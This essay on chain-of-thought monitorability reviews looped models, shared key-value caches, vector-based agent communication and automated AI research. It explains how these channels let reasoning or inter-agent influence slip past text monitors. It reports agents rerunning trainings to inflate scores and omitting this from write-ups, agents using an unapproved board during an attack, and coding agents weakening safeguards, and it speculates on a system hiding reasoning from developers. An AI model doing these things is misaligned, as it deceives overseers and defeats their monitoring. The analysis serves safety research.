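AISI tested Astra on mathematics before its release and estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes. *astra is hard to monitor* gives 5 to 9 minutes as the horizon to expect from Astra's general ability. At one doubling a year, the gap is roughly two years of progress. AISI had little time for the tests and warned that some of the problems might have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. Outsiders cannot check the result because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

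If the result is real, a modest increase in depth could explain much of it. Doubling the number of layers is equivalent to about 2.6 successive 30% increases. By the estimate from open models, that would raise the horizon about sixfold, for example from 5 minutes to 30. So a depth "within a factor of two" of an older model's could still make a large difference. But repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol.

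Another proposed explanation involves the key-value cache, which never carries information from higher layers to lower ones in an ordinary transformer. In a looped model it can, if the loops share cache space to save memory.

Geiping and colleagues tried this with Huginn by keeping the entries for only four loops at a time. Loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 9 overwrites loop 5, and so on until loop 29 overwrites loop 25. The first loop on the next token then reads the entry from loop 29 of the previous token, so information moves from a late stage of one token to an early stage of the next without passing through a word. It can go through another 28 loops before moving on again. At four layers per loop, each token adds 28 × 4 = 112 layers to the longest hidden chain, or about 112,000 layers over 1,000 tokens.

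Sharing the cache did not lower Huginn's score on the conversation test, but Huginn had not trained with a shared cache, so it could not have learned to use this route for long reasoning. The direction of sharing also matters, because nothing moves from a late stage to an early one if both loops of a model read only what the first loop stored. Nanbeige's developers tried a shared cache and rejected it because the model performed worse.

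We can only speculate about whether Astra shares its cache in this way, because OpenAI has not described that part of its design. Pachocki's statement would rule out such sharing if "depth" covers every route through the computation, but not if it counts only the layers that one token passes through.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of opaque serial depth removes this ambiguity because the longest chain can run by any route, including through the cache. Their software can calculate an upper limit on this depth for any neural network, and its results suggest that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary models. The version by Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research depends on the architecture, the training recipe and how a company runs the model. A company that doubled the number of loops after release would therefore have to report a higher figure, but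 ordinary reinforcement learning or a new prompt would not change it.

By either measure, depth alone cannot explain no-CoT horizons. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open models in recent years. If no-CoT horizons have meanwhile doubled every year, models must have learned to do more with each layer.

### Better pretraining also reduces the need for notes

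In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what makes written reasoning more or less useful for monitoring. It examined how four factors affect two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one.

Models that predicted text better after pretraining (those with lower perplexity) could do more without writing. Some architectural changes also raised this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling its notes. OpenAI predicts from these results that monitorability will keep declining.

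The finding about pretraining matters most for the question of efficiency. Human writing often gives a result without the working. A text might describe a school buying pencils and then state that each class received 49. To predict "49", a model has to do the arithmetic within its layers. A model that gets better at predicting such text may therefore get better at unwritten reasoning, even if developers do not intend it. All developers try to lower perplexity, because that improves a model at almost everything. So written reasoning can become less necessary even if every company keeps the standard transformer and never rewards brevity.

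draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link and argues that architectural changes, such as Astra's reported looping, can add to the effect. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, gives some of the figures. The post checks the relationship on 25 open models, using an alignment team's internal code, documents and messages to measure perplexity. It estimates that an internal OpenAI model has a horizon of 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, and that horizons will reach an hour in 2027 if the trend continues.

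Astra does not fit the trend well. OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line, which made Astra look normal. When draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark (a standard deviation here is the typical distance of a model from the line). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was about 8 standard deviations above the line on another benchmark. Because the benchmarks differ, we can't conclude that the newer model moved further from the trend. But the two results suggest that Astra's was not a one-off, and that better pretraining alone does not explain how much these models can do without writing out their reasoning. Looping, a shared cache and leaked test problems would each produce a gap like this, and these figures are not enough to tell them apart.

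The results on controllability are harder to interpret because the pattern has changed. In tests OpenAI published in March, models had little control over their notes, and further training reduced it. With Astra, however, control increased during reinforcement learning. Korbak also found that across several generations, models with more control over their notes tended to be better at working without them. One ability may support the other, or both may simply improve as models do.

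OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and they can overstate or understate the risk that a model's text hides its reasoning. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. Controllability tests whether a model can change its written reasoning when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted to hide something. But a model with a short no-CoT horizon might still leave out the one sentence that would have revealed what it was hiding.

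It is also unclear how far a horizon measured on mathematics applies to agents' work. A mathematics problem is fully stated at the start, and the model has to produce only one answer. An agent carrying out a long sabotage task would have to respond to events as they happened, and its actions would be visible even if its reasoning was not. AISI could not complete tests of Astra's monitorability on such tasks before the release.

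## Will AI agents exchange vectors instead of sentences?

Continuous thoughts and looped layers hide reasoning inside one model. When several models work together, one can also pass its internal vectors straight to another instead of writing a message. In experiments, this is several times faster than using text. But most of the speedup comes from not writing out the reasoning, and the vectors are of little use to a different kind of model, a tool or a person.

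### What one model can send another

Suppose one agent has solved the pencil problem and must tell another that each class gets 49 pencils. If it sends text, the sender runs a forward pass for every token of the message, and the receiver processes those tokens from its bottom layer up. Researchers have tried to skip parts of this process by sending the receiver vectors from different points in the sender's computation.

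*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had models debate by exchanging *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. The sender wrote in soft tokens, which are mixtures of token vectors. If it gave "49" a probability of 70% and "48" a probability of 30%, the mixture conveyed both probabilities to the receiver. The method needs models with the same vocabulary, and it improved accuracy by 0.5% to 5% over debates in text.

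In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) took vectors from deeper in the model. They paused the receiver partway through its layers, combined its hidden state with one from a middle layer of the sender, and let the receiver continue. The sender does not have to finish its forward pass. They report improvements of up to 27% over text messages, with less than a quarter of the compute.

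A key-value cache holds vectors from every layer for every token. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects the caches of two different models. Both models read the same question, and a separate network, the *fuser*, uses the sender's and receiver's caches to compute a correction, which it adds to the receiver's cache. A learned gate turns the correction on or off in each layer. Training on 500,000 general examples adjusts only the fuser.

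In their main tests, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For comparison, they also had the sender write a short analysis of each question for the receiver to read. With the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the averages over four multiple-choice tests were:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after fine-tuning on the same data | 41.5% |
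| Sender writes a text message | 42.6% |
| Fuser, with a second copy of the receiver as the sender | 46.4% |
| Fuser, with the other model as the sender | 48.0% |

The cache beat the text message by more than five points, but the comparison favours the cache. The fuser was trained on 500,000 examples to help the receiver, while the sender had no training in writing helpful messages. A second copy of the receiver, which adds no new knowledge, produced about nine and a half of the eleven points gained, so the other model's knowledge added only about one and a half.

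On one of the tests, the text version was slower mainly because the sender had to write a message. It took 1,596 milliseconds per question, and the sender spent 1,312 of them writing 80 tokens. The cache version took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser. The receiver's input was almost twice as long in the text version, but it took only 5 milliseconds longer to process.

The speedup from exchanging vectors instead of sentences depends on how much the sender would otherwise write. It averaged 1.5-fold with a small Llama model as the sender and 14-fold with Qwen3-4B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions and wrote at great length.

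### A team that thinks without writing

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, combined shared caches with continuous thoughts. Their system, LatentMAS, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 and requires no training. Every agent in a team is a copy of the same model with different instructions. In the sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver take turns:

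1. The planner reads the question and its instructions. The software takes its last hidden state, adjusts it and feeds it back as the next input. It does this up to 80 times, and the planner writes nothing.
2. The software puts the planner's entire cache, including these latent steps, in front of the critic's own cache.
3. The critic and then the refiner work in the same way, each with the caches of the agents before it.
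4. The solver receives everything and writes the answer in ordinary text.

The adjustment in step 1 makes up for the lack of training. A model's output vectors follow different patterns from its input vectors, so feeding them back unchanged would make its answers less accurate. The software calculates a table of numbers from the model's existing input and output layers, then multiplies each output vector by this table to make it resemble an input vector. This conversion improved accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tests.

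In a second, hierarchical version, agents for mathematics, science and code work separately, and a fourth agent combines their results. Zou, Qiu and colleagues tried both versions on nine tests of mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion. On each test, they compared LatentMAS with a single model and with the same kind of team exchanging text.

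LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as the text teams. It generated 70.8% fewer tokens in the sequential version and 83.7% fewer in the hierarchical one. The paper also reports accuracy gains of up to 14.6%, but that is the average improvement over a *single* model. The average gain over text teams was 2.8% in the sequential version and 4.6% in the hierarchical one. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, an explainer for the news site Axios, gives the 14.6% immediately after comparing LatentMAS with text-based agents, so readers could easily mistake it for the gain over text teams.

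These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the sequential version, with the time in seconds for each run:

| Test | Single model | Text team | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 50.0%, 12,891 tokens, 421 s | 53.3%, 38,596 tokens, 2,808 s | 56.7%, 8,953 tokens, 688 s |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.9%, 6,435 tokens, 813 s | 43.4%, 17,986 tokens, 5,771 s | 45.5%, 4,571 tokens, 854 s |
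| MedQA (medicine) | 53.0%, 2,098 tokens, 476 s | 75.0%, 4,260 tokens, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 1,555 tokens, 928 s |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 74.4%, 2,507 tokens, 502 s | 80.5%, 4,593 tokens, 1,619 s | 80.5%, 1,866 tokens, 497 s |

### The channel or the missing words?

Most of the accuracy gain comes from using a team. For this model, LatentMAS averaged 8.5 percentage points higher than the single model across the nine tests, and the text team averaged 7.2 points higher, so replacing text with vectors added about 1.3 points. Differences on individual tests can be as small as one question, which was LatentMAS's lead over the text team on the 30-question AIME.

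Even the benefit of using a team may be partly an artefact of the token limit. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, Zou, Qiu and colleagues stopped every output at 2,048 tokens. The single model averaged 1,280 tokens, so it probably reached the limit on some problems. A team produces several outputs, so it can use more tokens in total.

The speedup comes almost entirely from not writing out the reasoning. On AIME, the text team wrote about 30,000 more tokens per problem than LatentMAS. According to the formula in Erdil's paper, an 8-billion-parameter model running for one user on an H100 chip takes 4.8 milliseconds to write a token, or 2.4 minutes for 30,000. Reading 30,000 existing tokens takes less than a second of arithmetic at the chip's full speed, because the chip can process them together. Handing over a cache instead of text saves only this reading time.

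The LatentMAS paper proves that if two agents are copies of the same model, an agent that receives the other's cache produces the same output as one that receives the vectors behind that cache and processes them itself. Sending the cache saves computation but adds no information, so any gain in quality must come from the latent steps or from the extra context the receiver gets.

The latent steps seem to help. With the largest model, accuracy on three tests rose with the number of steps, peaked at around 40 to 80, and then levelled off or fell. But a team that exchanges text could also save a lot of time by writing less, since long messages were the main reason the text team was slow. Zou, Qiu and colleagues did not compare LatentMAS with agents told to keep their messages to a few dozen words.

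LatentMAS also still used words for the hard part of the work. On AIME, its solver wrote almost 9,000 tokens per problem, about 70% as many as a single model. The whole team took 63% longer than the single model, so a company satisfied with one model's answers would not save time by switching to a latent team.

The paper calculates that text might need 377 times as many tokens as this model has latent steps to express everything the vectors could hold. That figure, like the 7,400-fold ratio between a vector and a token, describes the vectors' capacity. The measured speedup was about fourfold.

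### Sharing a cache without giving up the text

The two savings are separate, so a developer can take one without the other. If the planner writes its plan in English, the software can pass the critic both the text and its cache. The critic then doesn't have to reprocess the plan, and a person can still read it.

But the cache for a text can hold information that the text itself does not. Fu and colleagues gave a single model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples and kept those for the question. The model answered 62.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.4% without the examples and 63.4% with the full cache. The entries for the question therefore held most of the benefit of the examples, even though the question's wording was the same in every case.

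Someone monitoring a team of agents that share caches could therefore read every word and still miss something that affected the next agent. The hidden influence in this experiment was harmless and limited to what the model could compute while reading. LatentMAS allows far more hidden computation, since three agents taking up to 80 latent steps each can run up to 240 sequential forward passes before the solver writes its first word.

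### How much data has to move

A cache is enormous compared with the text it represents. Consider a model with 64 layers. For every token, each layer stores one set of "keys" and one set of "values", and each set consists of 8 heads (groups) of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, a token takes up

64 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes,

or about 262 kilobytes. A message of 1,000 tokens therefore has a cache of 262 megabytes. The text itself takes about 4 kilobytes, some 65,000 times less. The table gives the time needed to move each, ignoring any delay before the first data arrives.

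| Route | Cache, 262 megabytes | Text, 4 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|
| Within an H100's memory, 3.35 terabytes a second | 0.08 ms | Negligible |
| Fast data-centre link, 400 gigabits a second | 5 ms | Negligible |
| Ordinary network, 1 gigabit a second | 2.1 s | 0.03 ms |
| Slower internet connection, 100 megabits a second | 21 s | 0.3 ms |

Transferring a cache between two agents on one machine adds almost no overhead. If both agents run on the same chip, the software may not have to move the cache at all, because the second agent can read it where it is.

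Across a network, whether it is faster to send the cache or the text depends on whether the text already exists. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 trillion operations to read 1,000 tokens, which takes 64 milliseconds on a chip that does a thousand trillion a second. If the sender has already written the text, sending the cache is faster only when the link carries more than about 33 gigabits a second. On a slower link, it is faster to send the text and have the receiver rebuild the cache.

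If the sender has to write those 1,000 tokens just for the receiver, this takes ten seconds at 100 tokens a second. Even the ordinary network can deliver a cache in less time.

Copies of the same model can also send much less data. By the theorem above, the receiver can rebuild the sender's cache from the vectors that went into the bottom layer. A vector of 5,120 numbers takes up 10 kilobytes, so 40 latent steps need about 410 kilobytes, which cross the ordinary network in 3 milliseconds. Zou, Qiu and colleagues send the full cache only to save the receiver the work of rebuilding it. Network speed therefore does little to limit communication between copies of one model, if the developer accepts a little extra computation.

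### What favours text

A model cannot use another model's vectors without a translator. Even with one, when Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with a converted version of the sender's, average accuracy on the four tests fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options. The method worked only when the translator, called a fuser, kept the receiver's own cache and added to it. The fuser had 478 million parameters, almost as many as either of the models it connected.

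A fuser also works in one direction between two particular models. Connecting ten models to one another would take 90 fusers, and a developer who updated one model might have to retrain 18 of them. If the models communicate in text instead, a new one can join immediately. Fu and colleagues describe connecting many models with a reasonable amount of training as an open problem.

The problem is worse when the models come from different companies. A firm that sells access to a closed model normally lets customers send and receive text, and it has little reason to share internal vectors that might help a competitor copy the model. Published standards for connecting agents to each other and to tools, such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, also define text messages.

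Vectors can replace agents' discussion of their work more easily than the work itself, because much of that work has to end in text. A search engine needs a query, a compiler needs code, and a customer needs an answer. Agents that write software leave most of their results in files, which other agents can read without a special channel.

Companies also keep records. According to Baronchelli, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. If each had been 1,000 tokens long, the text would take up about 280 megabytes and the caches about 18 terabytes. Companies could afford to store the caches, but nobody could interpret them without the exact model that produced them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for independently verifiable records of what powerful agents do, which would be hard to provide if the records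 could be read only with the developer's own model.

Debugging is also harder when agents exchange vectors. Fu and colleagues found cases where the sender misunderstood the question and led the receiver to a wrong answer. In a text exchange, an engineer can find the mistaken sentence. LatentMAS includes a "debug mode" that converts latent thoughts into text, but an engineer then has to trust that the conversion is accurate.

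Fu and colleagues argue that text often loses detail. In their example, a coding model tells a writing model where to insert a passage, but the instruction is ambiguous and the writing model puts it in the wrong place. The coding model's cache would have identified the exact position. In one experiment, the receiver's accuracy fell from 38.4% to 32.1% when it was given the sender's written analysis, but rose to 43.5% when it was given the sender's cache.

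Few of these obstacles apply to a company that runs many copies of its own model in its own data centre. The copies use the same internal representations, no other vendor has to agree, and the links are fast. The company would still want records and a way to find mistakes, but it could decide to do without them. Vector exchange is therefore most likely to start with closely linked subtasks whose intermediate messages nobody reads.

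### Beeps that anyone can decode

An efficient channel can still carry a readable message. GibberLink, a demonstration that Anton Pidkuiko and Boris Starkov built in 2025, became famous for appearing to show the opposite. In their video, two voice assistants discuss a hotel booking by phone, then switch from spoken English to rapid electronic beeps when they find out that they are both AI systems.

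The beeps encoded text. The developers had given the assistants access to ggwave, an open-source program that represents the bytes of a message as tones, and had told them when to use it. Anyone who runs ggwave on a recording can recover the words. With no human listening, the assistants had no need to convert text into speech and back, so using tones saved that computing.

A person who overheard the call would have understood nothing, but a monitor with the right software would have had a perfect transcript. Ordinary compressed files are also unreadable to people until software decodes them. However, no program can recover an exact English message from vectors, because they may never have been made from one.

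### Ordinary words with local meanings

Agents that keep using text can still become harder to follow, because groups develop their own conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents and had each pick a letter from a short list (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2025). Agents scored points for matching and lost points otherwise. They remembered only their own last few rounds and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. Whole groups still settled on the same letter, and a committed minority could later push a group to a different one.

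The agents needed only to agree, and every letter was equally short, so efficiency did not affect the outcome. The same is true of Baronchelli's later experiment, in which agents used words such as "red" for objects with no colour.

Agents also form conventions without any reward. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes Emergence World, an experiment that followed eight small populations of agents for days or weeks without asking them to invent expressions. One population came to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Another used "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's record could be held against it. The warning is shorter than its explanation, but "cold hands" has as many words as "independent reviewers".

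Outsiders can usually work out such phrases with some context. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, quotes one of the agents: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." This sounds like nonsense to a new reader, but "cold hands" presumably means independent reviewers, and the paper improved as three of them went through it. Downes also notes that agents picked up less slang when different language models took part. This fits the results with the negotiation bots, where an unfamiliar or fixed partner helped keep the wording ordinary.

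Baronchelli and colleagues later tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated towns and from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Most stayed local, but a few spread widely. About half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks still appeared in April or later.

Some names became part of the agents' tools. Agents in the towns built 50 shared tools, 29 of which were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. In one town, agents called a claim a "clean null" if they had tested it properly and found no effect. An agent then built a grading program that could return "CLEAN_NULL". A person could easily read the label but would have to examine the program to learn what counted as a proper test. A monitor can learn such meanings by comparing the words with what the agents do, but it has to do this for each group.

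Time pressure may push agents' conventions further from ordinary language. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for testing this. In one scenario, a stranger finds a sick alien and phones a doctor who knows how to treat it. The alien gets worse the longer the stranger spends describing symptoms and the doctor spends giving instructions. In another scenario, a spot-the-difference game, agents under pressure developed their own language. The researchers point out that a person can then no longer step in for one of the agents.

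Of the pressures in these experiments, this one is closest to what a company creates when it charges for time or tokens. But the agents still send symbols, which an observer can record, count and compare with the agents' actions.

### Do agents already have their own language?

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that AI agents had started to seek each other out, coordinate unexpectedly, and communicate "in language that humans don't understand, called neuralese". Raw Story's *Microsoft sends shivers online with 'insane' AI admission* (2026) reports that this passage attracted more attention than the rest of his post, which called for AI safety legislation.

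The claim about coordination has good support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to share an unapproved message board and used it to exchange discoveries and divide up work.

The agents communicated in unusual but readable text, not neuralese in the ordinary sense. In examples Baronchelli describes, one agent coined "RESETWATCH" in a message about a reset of their environment, and another used the name for a system that logged such resets. Agents also wrote "HOLD" to pause an action and "VETO" to block one. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, could read the messages and explain many of the conventions afterwards.

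Shorthand might count as neuralese under the broad definition in Microsoft's report, but only as long as readers can't understand it. The known examples under the narrower definition are systems such as Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS, which researchers built to communicate this way. Scribner notes that researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments, and that Smith did not say which agents use it or how common it is. Microsoft's draft code of conduct would forbid the company's own models to use neuralese.

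Smith may know of cases that Microsoft has not made public, and a company could connect its own agents this way without outsiders noticing. But agents are unlikely to start exchanging vectors spontaneously, the way they develop slang. An agent can coin a word by writing it, but to send a hidden state it would need control over the software that runs both models. An agent that works through an ordinary online service can only send and receive text. Someone, or an AI system with an engineer's access, would have to build the connection first.

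## Would AI systems that design their successors choose readable ones?

AI systems already do much of the engineering at the companies that build them, and several of those companies want them to take over the research too. A system with that job could add loops to the next model, feed that model's hidden states back into it, or connect agents through their caches. Whether it would depends on what its developers ask for and whether it needs readable text for its own work.

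### The argument for opacity

The case for expecting unreadable successors has four premises:

1. Automated researchers improve whatever their developers measure.
2. Speed and test scores are easier to measure than legibility.
3. Automated researchers can cheaply try unfamiliar designs, including ones that people would not have had time for.
4. They need human-readable intermediate steps less than people do.

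If all four are true, automated researchers will eventually find a design that runs faster or scores higher because it skips the text, and they will have no reason to reject it. This also depends on such a design existing. In published tests, reasoning in vectors has beaten well-trained written reasoning mainly on search puzzles, and only in small models.

### How much research AI systems do now

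According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which systems to scale up or release. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

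EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes newer estimates that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March. Part of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company that switched to reasoning in vectors would have to rewrite much of that code, which the agents still do poorly.

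Agents did even worse when they had to come up with the research idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied older methods to create it. Fable achieved no real gain. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still could not fully match it.

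So for now, people would make any decision at OpenAI to give up readable reasoning. This could change quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organisation METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Do automated researchers chase the score?

Epoch AI's test provides good evidence for the first premise. When the two models could not find a better method, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the method's average score. Both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned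 them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

Most tests of automated research also reward this kind of work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that existing evaluations cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. A new benchmark from OpenRSI has agents work "against fixed verifiers" and compares their results with a human recipe. An agent that did well on such tests would have learned to raise its score, and legibility would affect its choices only if it affected that score.

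### What architecture searches have scored

Some research teams have already let AI systems design parts of language models, so it is possible to check what they asked for. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system called ASI-Arch. Its agents propose a design, write the code, train a small model and analyse the result before they propose the next one. They worked on *linear attention*, which replaces the growing key-value cache with a memory of fixed size. The system ranked each design by

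fitness = ⅓ × [ σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score ]

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and the function σ limits how much a very large improvement counts. The judge was another language model, which scored the design's complexity, computational efficiency and novelty, and the elegance of its code. The formula does not reward a model for reasoning that people can follow.

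A judge could hardly have scored legibility anyway, because ASI-Arch tested its 1,773 designs in models with 20 million parameters, which are far too small to write a useful chain of thought. This is a practical reason to accept the second premise, since developers search with tiny models to save money and legibility can only be assessed in large ones.

Of the 1,773 designs, 105 beat existing ones in larger models with 340 million parameters. The best averaged 52.0% across 14 tests at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet, the design ASI-Arch started from, and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human design. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training methods, reports the same counts for architectures, so its architecture result is not independent.

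The search's five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, read text at little more than half its speed and used 42% to 99% more memory. The judge was supposed to consider efficiency, but its rating made up only a third of the score, and the system stopped a run for slowness only if the model trained at less than half the baseline's speed. Automated research therefore favours efficiency only as strongly as its developers specify.

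In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set a stricter limit, allowing each training step to take at most 1.2 times as long as in the starting design, GDN2. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as dynamical systems, and had them propose 80 designs. The score gave equal weight to predicting text, answering common-sense questions and finding facts in a long passage. The winning design added a second, simpler memory to GDN2 and beat it in all three categories at 1.3 billion parameters.

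They then repeated the search with a score based only on predicting text. The table shows results for the small models used in the search. Lower perplexity is better.

| Design | Perplexity, LAMBADA text | Common sense | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN2, the starting design | 54.7 | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| Winner when all three abilities counted | 52.3 | 43.3% | 29.8% |
| Winner when only text prediction counted | 46.4 | 42.3% | 26.7% |

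The narrower search found a design that was much better at predicting this text but worse than GDN2 at common sense, which was no longer part of the score. Each score was used in only one search, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, the result shows how a property can decline when it isn't scored, and legibility could decline in the same way.

### Could these searches have found neuralese?

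Both searches left legibility out of the score, yet neither produced a model that reasons in vectors. Limits that their developers set for other reasons made such a model unlikely. Liu and colleagues fixed the number of layers, which ruled out extra depth from loops, and required a design that could process many tokens in parallel during training. Continuous thoughts don't meet that requirement because each depends on the one before it.

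The speed limits would probably also have excluded full-bandwidth feedback, in which a model passes its last hidden state along with each word. Wang and colleagues' training schedules imply that steps with feedback take about two to three times the compute of ordinary steps. That is well above Liu and colleagues' 1.2-fold limit and at or above ASI-Arch's twofold limit. In these searches, the pressure for efficient training helped preserve the text bottleneck. A search that scored finished models on how little compute they need to answer hard questions could instead favor models that bypass it.

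The agents also explored unusual designs less than the third premise suggests, even though each of ASI-Arch's small models took under six hours of chip time. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the sources of the system's ideas. It attributed 52% to human papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to original thinking was under 7%. These designs mostly combined familiar parts, especially gates and convolutions, and rarely used exotic mechanisms. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) likewise finds that language models often propose a narrow range of patterns from their training data.

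Prompts can widen the range of designs a system tries. Without the scientific backgrounds, Liu and colleagues' team found its best design at iteration 22, while the full team was still finding better ones at iteration 68. An automated researcher would not need much originality to try latent reasoning. Human researchers have published dozens of latent reasoning designs, and ASI-Arch worked from a library of about 100 papers, which a developer could fill with papers on continuous thoughts.

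One part of legibility is as easy to measure as speed. Software can calculate a design's opaque serial depth before anyone trains it, so a search could reject designs above a certain depth just as Liu and colleagues rejected slow ones. This would not guarantee understandable text, which depends on later training. But because this depth can be measured, the second premise is only half right, and developers can choose whether to include legibility in a search.

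### Do automated researchers need readable text?

People at AI companies read less of the work than they used to. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that researchers at leading laboratories increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have major incentives to remove people from the research process, because the first to automate research would gain a decisive advantage.

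But a checker that is itself a language model also works best with text, because it learned to find mistakes in proofs, programs and explanations during pretraining, which included no vectors from other models. Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that written records can be useful to AI agents doing research. All the agents could read the team's shared results, and each kept private notes on why it had tried something and what it had learned. Removing the private notes lowered the best design's score from 1.04 to 0.56 on a scale where the starting design scores zero.

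But these notes described the research, not the reasoning of the models that the agents designed. An automated researcher could keep excellent notes in English while building a model that reasons in vectors. The stronger reason to keep the successor's reasoning readable is that somebody has to find out why it fails. A researcher who sees a written solution go wrong at 23 × 17 can adjust the training, but if six vectors lead to the wrong answer, the researcher knows only that something went wrong. Epoch AI's staff similarly relied on readable records when they found the admission about fishing for checkpoints. Without those records, they could still have discovered that the scores did not hold up, but not that the models had already identified the problem.

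A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests that readable notes could make a model more capable. A model could review its solution, insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here", continue from that point and train on the improved version. The post's author replied that models could eventually learn to reflect on their vectors too, but that this might be much harder.

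A system that wants its successor to follow the same instructions or share its goals also has to check that it does. Written reasoning would give it some evidence, but that may not be enough. Weaker models already have trouble following Astra's terse notes, and any system that designs a more capable successor is the weaker model. Vectors would be even harder to check because, as the experiments with shared caches showed, one model cannot use another's vectors without a trained translator.

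This gives the designing system a reason to want a successor that it can read, but not necessarily one that people can read. If the successor started as a copy of the designer, their internal vectors might remain similar enough for the designer to interpret the successor's. A system that wanted to hide something from its developers could then prefer vectors because it could read them and the developers could not. No experiment discussed here has tested what a system would choose.

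Agents can also weaken oversight during ordinary work, without designing a new architecture. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an incident report of 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Tools and hardware also favour text. Most work has to end in prose or code, so a model that thought in very different concepts would have to translate its conclusions. An automated researcher would face the same training obstacles as a human one, including the loss of parallel processing. It might solve them sooner, but until then it would have the same reason to keep using text.

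### Thirteen arguments

*13 Arguments* (2025) collects the reasons people in the field give for and against a transition to neuralese. These reasons apply no matter who does the research. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | For a transition | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Most of the information in a hidden state is lost when the model picks a token | Training data is in natural language, so a model may need a lot of training to reason well in anything else |
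| Training | Companies now spend far more on training after pretraining, where vectors have less of a disadvantage | A model that feeds its states back cannot process all tokens in parallel |
| Track record | Many researchers are working on such models | After decades of work, none performs well at scale |
| People | Some people seem to think without words | Most people think in words and find it useful to write things down |
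| Depth | Training may find better ways to combine steps inside a model than in its text | Deeper models take longer to process each batch of data |
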